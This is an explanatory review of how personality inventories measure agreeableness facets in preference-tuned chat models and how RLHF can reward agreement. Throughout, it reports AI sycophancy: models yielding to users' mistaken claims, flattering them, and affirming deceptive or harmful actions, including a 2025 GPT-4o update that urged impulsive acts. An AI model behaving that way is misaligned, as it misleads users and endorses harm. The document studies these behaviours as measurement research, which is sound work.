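# Measuring the facets of agreeableness in preference-tuned language models

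## Why agreeableness is measured in chat models

Agreeableness is the personality trait that separates warm, trusting and cooperative people from cold, suspicious and quarrelsome ones. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires, and in the early 2020s researchers began giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to act as assistants tend to rate themselves as more agreeable than the raw models they came from.

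That result could be good or bad. Agreeable people help others and avoid hurting them, but they also tend to give way in arguments. Users want an assistant that hurts nobody, but they have much less use for one that drops a correct answer as soon as they object to it. The worry arises because developers train chat models by rewarding answers that people like, and people can like an answer because it is kind or because it agrees with them.

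### From rated items to a score

A personality questionnaire, or inventory, is a list of short statements, called items, that the respondent rates on a numbered scale. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on personality in language models, reprints a typical item: "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others." The respondent rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

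Agreeing with some items, such as "Love a good fight", counts against agreeableness. Psychologists call these reverse-keyed items. In the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free public collection of items, an ordinary item's score is its rating and a reverse-keyed item's score is six minus its rating. The scale score is the sum of the item scores.

Most longer personality inventories add up item scores to measure facets, which are narrow traits such as trust or modesty, and combine facets into domains, which are broad traits such as agreeableness. *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019) describes this scoring for the 120-item IPIP-NEO-120. Each facet has four items, so its score runs from 4 to 20, and the domain score is the average of six facet scores.

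Averaging the six facets into one agreeableness score hides differences between people. Suppose one respondent scores 20 on cooperation and 12 on altruism, while another scores 12 on cooperation and 20 on altruism. If their other four facets match, their agreeableness scores are identical, though the first mostly avoids quarrels and the second mostly helps people. Some facets also follow overall agreeableness much more closely than others. Kajonius and Johnson analysed answers from 320,128 people in the United States and estimated how closely each facet followed its domain, on a measure where 1 means almost perfectly and 0 means not at all. The estimate was 0.91 for altruism and 0.13 for modesty, so a person's agreeableness is good evidence of their altruism but very weak evidence of their modesty.

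The IPIP-NEO-120 is based on the Big Five, or five-factor model, which describes personality with five domains: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Each domain is a continuous scale, and a person has a position on all five. Agreeableness is a wide domain that includes sympathy, a dislike of conflict, and honest dealing, which is assessed with reverse-keyed items such as "Cheat to get ahead".

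HEXACO, the main alternative, has six domains. The psychologists Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton recount in *History* that they began building its inventory in 2000 to match the six dimensions that had emerged from studies of personality words in various languages. The extra domain, Honesty-Humility, covers sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. HEXACO agreeableness is correspondingly narrower, and its opposite pole is anger. One of its four facets is Flexibility, and *Scale Descriptions*, also by Lee and Ashton, says high scorers on it go along with other people's suggestions "even when these may be unreasonable". Low scorers on Sincerity, a facet of Honesty-Humility, flatter people to get favours. High scorers on Altruism avoid causing harm, but Altruism straddles three domains, so Lee and Ashton score it separately and leave it out of all six domain totals. A chat model's high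 HEXACO agreeableness score therefore partly reflects a readiness to give way, but it doesn't reflect Altruism, the facet closest to not hurting people.

### How preference tuning can reward agreement

A chat model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers. They then use preference tuning, which trains the model on human or model judgements of which answers are better. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

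It begins with comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference d between the two rewards, and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that high-reward answers become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.)

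Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how preference tuning affects agreement. In the ideal case, the tuned model's probability of giving an answer is the starting probability multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward one point higher than every correcting answer. The tuned model then agrees about 40% of the time with β at 1, and about 65% with β at 2. A small difference in reward is enough to cause this even if nobody wants a flatterer, but there is little for training to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake.

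Shapira and colleagues suggest that rewards lean towards agreement because raters may find an agreeing answer more supportive or face-saving, or may share the user's mistake. To measure how often this happens, they took prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correcting replies scored higher on the rest. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of several sampled replies, agreement with the error rose on prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

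The human judgements themselves seem to favour agreement less strongly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three collections of human comparisons for how far they sided with the user. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices from the AI company Anthropic, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three collections, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right.

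The average combines some very different results, however. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters disfavoured it by 2.3 points. So the common explanation, that people like hearing they are right and models learn to tell them so, holds for some raters on some questions. Even a modest preference may still matter a lot in training, since optimisation can amplify it.

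Chat models also learn from judgements about safety. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of the method from 2022, used separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness and reported a tension between the two aims. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers for the first dataset. For the second, they wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmless reply. Models trained on both datasets were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness alone. A finished assistant may therefore have learned to please from one dataset and to refuse from the other.

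### Sycophancy and harmlessness as behaviours

Sycophancy means agreeing with, yielding to or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. An assistant that agrees with a correct claim is not being sycophantic, which is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and make no assumption about intent.

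Sycophancy has no settled definition. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and distinguished sycophancy towards a user's positions, such as giving in on a factual question, from sycophancy towards the user as a person, such as inflated praise. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. Benchmarks also test different behaviours. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice. A correlation between a personality score and "sycophancy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which behaviour the researchers tested.

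Harmlessness means not assisting, endorsing or committing harm, and the evidence for it is again behaviour. An assistant can be both sycophantic and harmless in the same conversation. For example, it might call a user's hopeless business plan brilliant, then refuse to help the user forge bank statements to get a loan.

Safety testing can miss this combination. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. It also says that several changes together had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The safety evaluations that could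 block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy.

An assistant that tells a user their lie was justified can flatter the user and endorse the harm at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception, illegality or other harms.

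An assistant that scores high on agreeableness may be kind, compliant or both, and facet scores might distinguish these. In HEXACO terms, a flatterer should combine high Flexibility with low Sincerity, while a harmless assistant should score high on Altruism whatever its Flexibility. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) proposes three kinds of sycophancy, in which a model agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and assigns each a combination of HEXACO facets. All three combinations include high Flexibility, but only approval-seeking includes low Sincerity. Jain and colleagues argue that two models with the same overall sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and need different remedies. However, the combinations are hypotheses, and they were tested mainly by instructing a model to act each one out. This leaves open whether an assistant's own questionnaire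 answers would reveal the same differences.

### Self-description, role-play and behaviour

Studies in this field measure self-description, role-play and behaviour, and role-play is easy to confuse with the other two. Self-description is how a model rates itself when it answers as the default assistant, with no character assigned. Role-play is how it answers under a persona prompt, which tells it to be a certain character or have certain traits. Behaviour is what it does in situations such as when a user pushes back on a correct answer or asks for help with a fraud. Wen and colleagues draw part of this distinction in their review, using "self-assessment" for the personality a model has without instruction and "exhibition" for the personality that researchers make it display.

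Some of the default assistant remains when a model takes on a character. In one case from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had taken on the role of an engineer. When asked whether it was a large language model, it answered that it was, and that it was also an engineer. *Many Are My Names* (2026) looked for the same overlap inside models by breaking their internal activity into separate features. Features tied to the assistant's traits stayed active when the model played a role but were absent when it wrote characters in a story. A model's score in character is therefore likely to mix the character with the underlying assistant, and it cannot substitute for a score from the assistant alone.

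Telling a model to be agreeable can change how it describes itself much more than how it behaves. When Han and colleagues gave models this instruction, the models' self-rated agreeableness on a questionnaire rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95). They also had the models answer moral dilemmas, then presented each dilemma again, preceded by a user's opposing opinion. The instruction had almost no effect on how often the models switched to the user's side (a coefficient of 0.03, p = 0.67). The study tested the effect of assigning agreeableness as a whole on one kind of sycophancy. It leaves open whether differences between models' uninstructed self-descriptions predict anything.

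Some measures fall between a questionnaire and a real conversation. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, object that inventories rely on a model's ratings of how far it agrees with statements about itself. They instead use situational judgement tests, which describe a realistic problem and offer several plausible actions. Picking an action is closer to behaviour than rating an adjective, but the answer is still multiple-choice, and a model that picks the honest option on a test may give in when a real user insists.

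## Choosing an inventory and its facets

Finding out whether a chat model gives way to people or merely avoids hurting them requires an inventory that scores the facets of agreeableness separately. Three suitable inventories are the IPIP-NEO and the BFI-2, which both follow the Big Five, and the HEXACO. The choice matters because each builds its agreeableness score from different material, and two facets with similar names can consist of quite different items.

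### The facets side by side

The original IPIP-NEO has 300 items, ten for each of its 30 facets. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, selected four items per facet to make the IPIP-NEO-120, and Maples, Williamson and colleagues, in *The IPIP-NEO-60*, selected two. The BFI-2 has 60 items, four for each of its 15 facets.

| Inventory | Facet | A high scorer... |
|---|---|---|
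| IPIP-NEO | Trust | believes what people say and assumes good intentions |
| IPIP-NEO | Morality | doesn't cheat, use or obstruct others |
| IPIP-NEO | Altruism | likes helping and is concerned about others |
| IPIP-NEO | Cooperation | doesn't pick fights, yell, insult or take revenge (120-item form) |
| IPIP-NEO | Modesty | doesn't boast or feel superior |
| IPIP-NEO | Sympathy | feels for people who are worse off |
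| BFI-2 | Compassion | is soft-hearted and helpful |
| BFI-2 | Respectfulness | is polite and doesn't start arguments |
| BFI-2 | Trust | thinks the best of people |
| HEXACO | Forgivingness | trusts people again after they have behaved badly |
| HEXACO | Gentleness | is reluctant to judge others harshly |
| HEXACO | Flexibility | avoids arguments and goes along with suggestions |
| HEXACO | Patience | is slow to anger |
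| HEXACO, outside all six domains | Altruism | avoids causing harm and is generous to the weak |

Two of the six IPIP-NEO agreeableness facets (altruism and sympathy) and one of the three BFI-2 agreeableness facets (compassion) measure care for others. HEXACO agreeableness does not include it, and mostly measures how someone reacts when other people annoy, wrong or contradict them.

A respondent who helps strangers, never cheats, and argues every point to the end would score as fairly agreeable on the IPIP-NEO, because most of its agreeableness facets concern helping and fair dealing. On the HEXACO, the same person would score low on Flexibility, and kindness would not offset that in the agreeableness total. A report that a model "scored high on agreeableness" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which inventory the researchers used.

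### Where modesty and honesty belong

The inventories also differ in where they place modesty and honesty. The IPIP-NEO counts modesty and morality as part of agreeableness, while the HEXACO puts the closest facets, Modesty and Fairness, in Honesty-Humility alongside Sincerity. The IPIP's index of scales lists both the IPIP-NEO's agreeableness facet and the HEXACO's Honesty-Humility facet under a single heading for humility and modesty.

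*Characteristic Characteristics* (Brocklebank, Pauls and colleagues, 2011) tested which arrangement better fits 20,993 people's responses to the 300-item IPIP-NEO. Each item became a point in a network, with stronger links between items that people answered alike, and an algorithm then divided the network where the links were weakest.

When the researchers asked for five groups, the result was very close to the Big Five. The algorithm put 286 of the 300 items in the same groups as factor analysis, the standard statistical method for finding broad traits in questionnaire answers. When they asked for six groups, a new group of 34 items appeared that looked a lot like Honesty-Humility. Fifteen of its items came from agreeableness, and 13 of those came from morality and modesty. These 13, which include "Cheat to get ahead" and "Seldom toot my own horn", are about two-thirds of the 20 items in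 those two facets. Another 18 items came from conscientiousness, half of them from dutifulness, which has items such as "Tell the truth".

This is decent but not conclusive support for keeping honesty and modesty apart from agreeableness. Factor analysis of the same answers found no separate group for honesty and modesty. Its sixth factor had only seven items, most of them about self-consciousness. The best number of groups was five or six, depending on a setting for how similar two items had to be to count as strongly linked, and Brocklebank and colleagues regard both solutions as correct. The HEXACO also places anger at the low end of agreeableness, but every item from the IPIP-NEO anger facet stayed with neuroticism.

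If the 30 facets were natural units, the sorting should have become more stable at around 30 groups, but it didn't. The boundaries between facets therefore depend a good deal on how the test's creators grouped the items. This makes a facet's name weak evidence of what the facet measures, and the only way to find out is to read the items. The facets aren't arbitrary, though, since Johnson found that people answer the items within a facet fairly consistently.

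### What the cooperation items are about

An assistant could get the top score on the IPIP-NEO's Cooperation facet without being prone to giving way, even though Cooperation sounds like the facet closest to that behavior. In the 120-item form, its four reverse-keyed items are "Love a good fight", "Yell at people", "Insult people" and "Get back at others". A respondent who strongly disagrees with all four scores 20 out of 20. An assistant could truthfully answer that way and still defend a correct answer through ten rounds of objections, as long as it stayed polite. The 60-item form keeps only "Insult people" and "Get back at others".

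Johnson's method of shortening the inventory probably explains some of this. He began with the ten original items for each facet and repeatedly dropped the one that correlated least with the others, until four were left. He then replaced near-duplicates. This method tends to keep a facet's most closely related items and drop the more peripheral ones, and for cooperation the most closely related items appear to be about hostility.

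Johnson's analysis of two very large internet samples supports the same conclusion. He reduced the 30 facet scores to five statistical dimensions and measured how closely each facet followed each dimension, where 1 is a perfect match. The ten-item cooperation scale followed agreeableness closely (0.81) and neuroticism only slightly, in the opposite direction (−0.22). The four-item scale followed neuroticism most closely, again in the opposite direction. People who score high on the four-item scale are therefore mainly people who don't lose their temper, which in HEXACO terms is closer to Patience than to Flexibility.

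The ten-item cooperation scale seems to cover disagreement as well. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026), which applies the same facet names to personality in life stories, describes low cooperation as enjoying confrontation and contradicting others, and high cooperation as not imposing one's will. None of the four short-form items mentions contradicting anyone, so this description probably draws on the longer form. Kajonius and Johnson have published the scoring keys for both lengths, and a researcher who wants to use long-form cooperation to measure yielding should read the ten items first. Four of them are the aggression items from the short form, so the total will mix hostility with whatever the other six measure. It would be better to score the disagreement items separately.

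The rest of the short agreeableness scale is no closer to yielding. Of its 24 items, eight are about mistreating people (morality and cooperation), eight are about caring for them (altruism and sympathy), four are about trust and four are about self-regard. No item is about changing one's mind or conceding a point. The nearest is "Trust what people say". So when a model gets a high agreeableness score on the IPIP-NEO-120, the score reflects a self-description as kind and well-behaved, and it contains almost no information about compliance. (Seventeen of the 24 items are reverse-keyed, so a habit of agreeing or disagreeing with everything can move the score too.)

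### Yielding and flattery in the HEXACO

Flexibility is the HEXACO facet that concerns yielding. Lee and Ashton describe people who score low on it as stubborn and willing to argue. A chat model looks similar when it defends its answer against a user's objections.

Flexibility covers reasonable compromise as well as giving in. If it means the same thing in a model as in a person, it should predict how often the model changes its answer under pressure, whether the user is right or wrong. Only changes away from a correct answer are sycophantic, so a study that counts every change would make Flexibility look like a better predictor of sycophancy than it is.

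Flattery belongs mainly to Sincerity, but low scorers on that facet flatter people to obtain favours, and this motive may not fit a chat model well. A model could praise a bad poem because raters preferred encouraging answers during training, without anything like the desire for a favour. In that case Gentleness could be the better predictor, since its high scorers are reluctant to judge others harshly, which in an assistant could lead to soft and inflated feedback. A researcher testing for flattery should therefore record both facets, because low Sincerity would suggest ingratiation and high Gentleness would suggest leniency.

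Forgivingness and Patience, which concern grudges and temper, have much less to do with either behaviour. A chat model has good reason to deny holding grudges or losing its temper. Because these are two of the four HEXACO agreeableness facets, a model could get a high domain score with only average Flexibility, so the domain total is a poor substitute for the Flexibility score.

Researchers have sometimes looked outside both inventories for a measure of yielding. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios to test 20 patterns of behaviour in language models. It takes sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty from the HEXACO, but takes yielding, obedience and social acceptance from a separate instrument, the GCS. The IPIP index also has scales for submissiveness and conformity, which may measure compliance more directly than any agreeableness facet does.

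### Predictions if the human meaning carried over

The content of the items suggests which facets should go with which behaviours in a chat model, but it can't establish that they do. Even in people, self-ratings of agreeableness match what others observe only loosely. Johnson compared 160 people's self-ratings with ratings by acquaintances and found weaker agreement for agreeableness than for any other domain, with correlations of 0.29 for the long form and 0.25 for the short one. Among its facets, sympathy had the highest correlations (0.44 and 0.35) and morality the lowest (0.14 and 0.09), and morality's short-form correlation was too small to distinguish from chance. Someone who disagrees with "Take advantage of others" may be honest, or may just know that agreeing would look bad.

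All the entries below are hypotheses. "More" means models with higher scores on the facet should show more of the behaviour, "less" means they should show less of it, and a dash means the items give no clear reason to expect either.

| Facet | Yielding (hypothesis) | Flattery (hypothesis) | Harmlessness (hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXACO Flexibility | More | Perhaps more | – |
| HEXACO Gentleness | Perhaps more | More, as softened criticism | – |
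| HEXACO Forgivingness and Patience | – | – | Perhaps more, as less hostility |
| HEXACO Sincerity | – | Less | Perhaps more, as less manipulation |
| HEXACO Altruism | – | – | More |
| IPIP-NEO Morality | – | Less | More |
| IPIP-NEO Altruism and Sympathy, BFI-2 Compassion | – | – | More |
| IPIP-NEO Cooperation, 4 items | – | – | More, as less abuse |
| IPIP-NEO Cooperation, 10 items | Perhaps more | – | More, as less abuse |
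| BFI-2 Respectfulness | Perhaps more | – | More, as less abuse |
| IPIP-NEO and BFI-2 Trust | More | – | Perhaps less |
| IPIP-NEO and HEXACO Modesty | Unclear | Unclear | – |

Trust is the oddest row because both Big Five inventories count it towards agreeableness, but a high score could go with less harmless behaviour. A model that takes people at their word should accept a user's mistaken correction more readily and be easier to fool with an innocent-sounding reason for a dangerous request, such as a claim to be a locksmith or a nurse.

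Either high or low modesty could contribute to sycophancy. A modest model might defer because it rates its own judgement low, while an immodest one might flatter people to be well liked. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Abdullah and Yost (2025) include low modesty in one of their hypothetical recipes for sycophancy, but also propose that modesty may amplify sycophancy.

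One weakness of the harmlessness predictions, not shown in the table, is that items such as "Cheat to get ahead" describe a person's own misconduct for their own benefit, whereas a chat model mostly does harm by helping someone else to do it. An assistant that writes a student's exam essay hasn't cheated to get ahead in any ordinary sense, so the model could truthfully disagree with the item as worded and still write the essay. HEXACO Altruism fits better because it covers reluctance to hurt others in general, though it also leaves out helping someone else to cause harm.

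The prediction about Sincerity is probably the most likely to fail, because it requires a flattering model to describe itself as insincere. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) found that the seven models it examined mostly described themselves in socially desirable ways on the scales they answered consistently enough to interpret. If flattering models rate themselves as sincere, the correlation will vanish or even reverse.

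### Which inventory for which question

The HEXACO is the better choice for the main question here, whether an agreeable model is compliant, kind or both, because it scores yielding (Flexibility), honesty (Sincerity) and care for others (Altruism) separately. The interesting comparison is between these three scores. Researchers should use a form that includes Altruism, since a form limited to the six domains omits it.

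IPIP also has free scales that approximate the HEXACO facet scales. In IPIP's *A Comparison between the Scales in Lee and Ashton's HEXACO Personality Inventory*, the free Sincerity scale correlates 0.62 with the original, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error. The figures for Modesty are 0.71 and 0.88. A weak result for flattery on the free Sincerity scale could therefore be partly due to differences between that scale and the original.

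The IPIP-NEO suits studies that compare a model's self-description with people's across many facets. Johnson's samples included 307,313 people who took the 300-item form and 619,150 who took the 120-item form. He made the short form because 300 items are too many for most people who are also filling in other questionnaires. Length matters much less for a language model, so the long form is usually the better choice. Its scales are also more consistent. In the large internet samples, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items in a scale correlate, was 0.77 for cooperation with ten items and 0.71 with four. In a community sample of about 500 people, the values were 0.72 and 0.56.

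The BFI-2 is enough when a researcher needs only a rough profile. Its three agreeableness facets (compassion, respectfulness and trust) separate care from courtesy, but it has no facet for modesty, honesty or flexibility, so it can't reliably distinguish a polite model from a pliable one. The Big Five Aspect Scales, also compact, divide agreeableness into compassion and politeness, with ten items for each in the IPIP version.

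Researchers who can use two inventories can follow Bodroža and colleagues, who gave their models both a Big Five and a HEXACO questionnaire. Using both allows a direct check on the cooperation problem. If a model scores near the maximum on short-form cooperation but only moderately on Flexibility, its high agreeableness score came from politeness. Researchers should publish the facet scores along with the exact items, because a "cooperation" score may be based on ten items or only two.

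## Administering and scoring the inventory

Once researchers have chosen an inventory, they have to turn it into prompts, and small decisions at this stage can change a model's score. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure in enough detail to serve as a running example. The researchers gave nine chat models seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, in English and Chinese. They repeated each questionnaire five times per language, for a total of 14,130 questions.

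### Who the model answers as

Shao and colleagues put the general test rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The user's message contained one item, its rating scale, and instructions for the model to answer as the AI it is, based on its usual tendencies and without role-play. The model had to output a number, or "N/A" if the item had no stable counterpart in an AI.

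Asking a model to pretend to be a person measures something other than the model's own agreeableness. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) used one prompt that asked the model to answer a series of questions with a letter, and another that asked for the answers of an average adult American in a given year. On a personality inventory, a high agreeableness score under the second prompt would describe how the model portrays Americans. Vaguer human framings don't seem to help either. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, started prompts with "You are a normal person". On average, the ten models they tested this way became less consistent in how they answered a statement and its opposite.

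When a model is asked to answer as an AI, some items are trivially false of it. One of the four items in the short cooperation facet is "Yell at people". A model without a voice could reasonably answer "N/A" or disagree strongly. The first answer leaves a gap in the data, and the second receives the highest cooperation score for that item. Researchers can find such items by trying two or three versions of the framing and checking which ratings change sharply. A model that reports loving large parties is probably answering as if it were human.

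Hidden instructions can also affect the framing. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends testing models through a developer's programming interface (API) because chat websites may add memory or custom instructions.

### One item per request

Shao and colleagues sent each item as a separate request, with no record of earlier answers. *CAPE* (2025) proposes keeping the earlier questions and answers in view, arguing that this is more realistic. But a model that has rated "Trust others" 5 can then refer to that rating when it reaches "Distrust people" and make the two answers consistent. The trust facet will look coherent even if the model would have answered the second item differently on its own. Lin warns that unusually high consistency can mean a model is generating a coherent story instead of responding to each item.

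Presenting each item in a separate request prevents earlier items and answers from affecting later ones, so item order doesn't matter. Five runs of a 120-item inventory take only 600 requests. If a facet's items agree closely in one long conversation but not in separate requests, the agreement came from the conversation.

### Option order, labels and wording

In 2023 Shu and colleagues showed that trivial formatting changes could greatly affect models' answers. They put 693 statements from 39 questionnaires to 17 models, asked for yes or no, and varied details such as spacing and punctuation. Adding one space after a colon cut one model's share of valid answers from 100% to zero. GPT-4 was much steadier but still changed 5% to 12% of its answers, depending on the formatting change.

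Most models gave the same answer more than 70% of the time when "Yes" and "No" swapped places, but a model that answers yes to everything passes that test easily. The study also reversed the meaning of statements, which is a harder test because the answer should flip. Ten of the 15 models in this part of the study did about as well as chance or worse on this test. Only three (Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) reached 60% on all the consistency tests. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reported that personality scores also differed significantly between three equivalent ways of asking the same questions.

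Those models are obsolete, but newer small models have the same weakness. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave the Big Five Inventory to 13 open models playing assigned characters. For each item, they combined five versions each of the character description, the instruction, the item and the option labels (such as 1–5, I–V and x1–x5). Answers to equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the labels moved the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. If the answers to all four items in a facet shift half a point in the same direction, the facet score moves two points on its 4–20 range. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to leading assistants.

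The usual remedy for order effects is to average over several orders. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) asked each exam question four times, so that every option appeared once in every position. Shuffling would make an agreement scale confusing, so it's simpler to run it once from "disagree" to "agree" and once in reverse. The researcher should report the difference between the two runs as well as their average, because a model that always picks the first option scores 1 in one order and 5 in the other, and the average of 3 looks like a moderate opinion.

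### Temperature, repeats and reliability

Reliability is how consistent a score is across occasions, items or wordings. A score can be reliable in one of these ways and unreliable in another, so repeating a single prompt is only a partial test.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model in principle always picks the most likely word. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used zero when they gave 56 tuned models the 300-item IPIP-NEO and a set of risk questionnaires and tasks. Shao and colleagues kept each API's default, which is closer to what users get but makes answers vary between runs. Lin points out that answers can vary even at zero because of rounding differences in the computation, changes to the provider's systems and unannounced model updates. Repeated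 runs are therefore still needed at zero, and checking whether another wording would give the same score requires a separate test.

Lin suggests running the inventory 5 to 100 times, depending on how much the answers vary, or until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than about 0.2 points either side of the mean score on a five-point scale. Meeting the confidence interval target takes about a dozen runs if the standard deviation between runs is 0.3, and four if it is 0.1.

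Repeated runs of the inventory can mislead in two ways. Some research software stores a reply and returns it whenever the same question comes up, which makes a model look perfectly stable. Lin recommends turning off this storage or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Researchers may also treat five runs of one model as five independent respondents, which makes differences look more certain than they are. When Shao and colleagues compared Chinese providers with international ones, they averaged each model's runs first, so their sample was nine models rather than 90 runs.

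To measure stability over time, researchers should repeat the inventory at a later date, as Bodroža and colleagues did with their models. They should also record the exact model version and the date of each test, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

### Reading the answer

Most studies take the rating from the text the model writes, but it can also be calculated from the probabilities the model gives each possible rating. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gives 55% to "4" and 45% to "5". At temperature zero it always writes the most probable token, 4, but the weighted average is 4.45. A slight change in the prompt could change the written answer from 4 to 5 while the average barely moves, so written ratings can make a model look less consistent than it is.

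Scoring from token probabilities also has drawbacks. The most likely first token doesn't always match the answer the model would write out in full, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge. Rescaling the probabilities can also hide refusals. If a model was about to write "As an AI", the five rating tokens might share only 3% of the probability. Rescaling that 3% to 100% produces a normal-looking rating for a question the model was going to decline. Researchers should check how much probability the valid options had before rescaling.

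Many commercial models can only be tested through written answers, and Meyer and colleagues used only this method for the ten proprietary models they tested. They tried both methods on open models, and their main finding about biased answering, described below, held for both.

### Refusals and missing answers

A strict prompt can eliminate refusals. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) requires the model to answer with one of five exact phrases and warns it that any other words will make the response invalid. This gives tidy data, but the model can't indicate that an item makes no sense for it.

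Shao and colleagues allowed models to answer "N/A", but they resubmitted any item whose reply was empty, a refusal, "N/A" or otherwise unusable, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid rating. They counted an item as missing only if all five attempts failed. This rule hides many failed attempts. If a model declines an item 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will decline all five times with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. About two-thirds of such items would therefore get a rating and look like ordinary answers. It would be better to also publish the share of first attempts that failed.

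Missing answers damage facet scores more than domain scores. Shao and colleagues averaged the valid items remaining in a scale, even if there was only one. That is tolerable for a ten-item scale with one gap, but a facet in the IPIP-NEO-120 has only four items. If a model skipped a quarter of the items at random, only about 32% of its facets would be complete. Gaps can also change what a facet score measures. An assistant might decline "Love to help others" because it doesn't love anything, and its altruism score would then depend mostly on items about indifference. Researchers should report the number of valid answers beside each facet score.

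### What the nine models answered

Even after the retries, 13.32% of items in the study by Shao and colleagues had no valid answer. The rate was 1.94% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, about 3% for the two Claude models, 10.90% for GPT-5.4 and 37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rates could differ greatly between models from the same company, as the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash had a rate of 16.84%. Every model had a higher rate in English than in Chinese (17.16% against 9.48% overall).

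Missing answers were concentrated in items that involve describing feelings or social life. Emotional stability had 27.44% of answers missing, while scales about dominance, sadistic impulses and excuses for wrongdoing had less than 3.4%. The agreeableness scale came from a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with 17.76% missing overall. The published rates for three of its five domains imply that agreeableness and openness averaged about 7%, so missing answers are less of a concern for agreeableness than the overall rate suggests.

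The models scored clearly above the midpoint of the agreeableness scale. Of the study's 20 dimensions, agreeableness was among the six that scored furthest above their midpoints, and also among those on which the models differed most. Scores tended to be lower in Chinese than in English. The questionnaire doesn't divide agreeableness into facets, so the study can't show whether the models described themselves as kind, compliant or both.

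Most models' answers correlated highly between runs, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini among the steadiest and Kimi-K2 lower. A classifier trained on the ratings from four runs could identify which model had produced a fifth run about 81–83% of the time, against 11% by chance. A classifier using only the pattern of missing answers was correct 67–78% of the time.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), by contrast, found that models' scores varied widely across repeated measurements and were sensitive to changes in the input. The two results may be compatible, because Shao and colleagues repeated an identical prompt within eight days. When they later used a slightly reworded prompt, some models' ratings and missing answers changed noticeably, though GPT-5.4's ratings changed little. They ran the new prompt more than two months after the first, so model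 updates could have caused some of the change.

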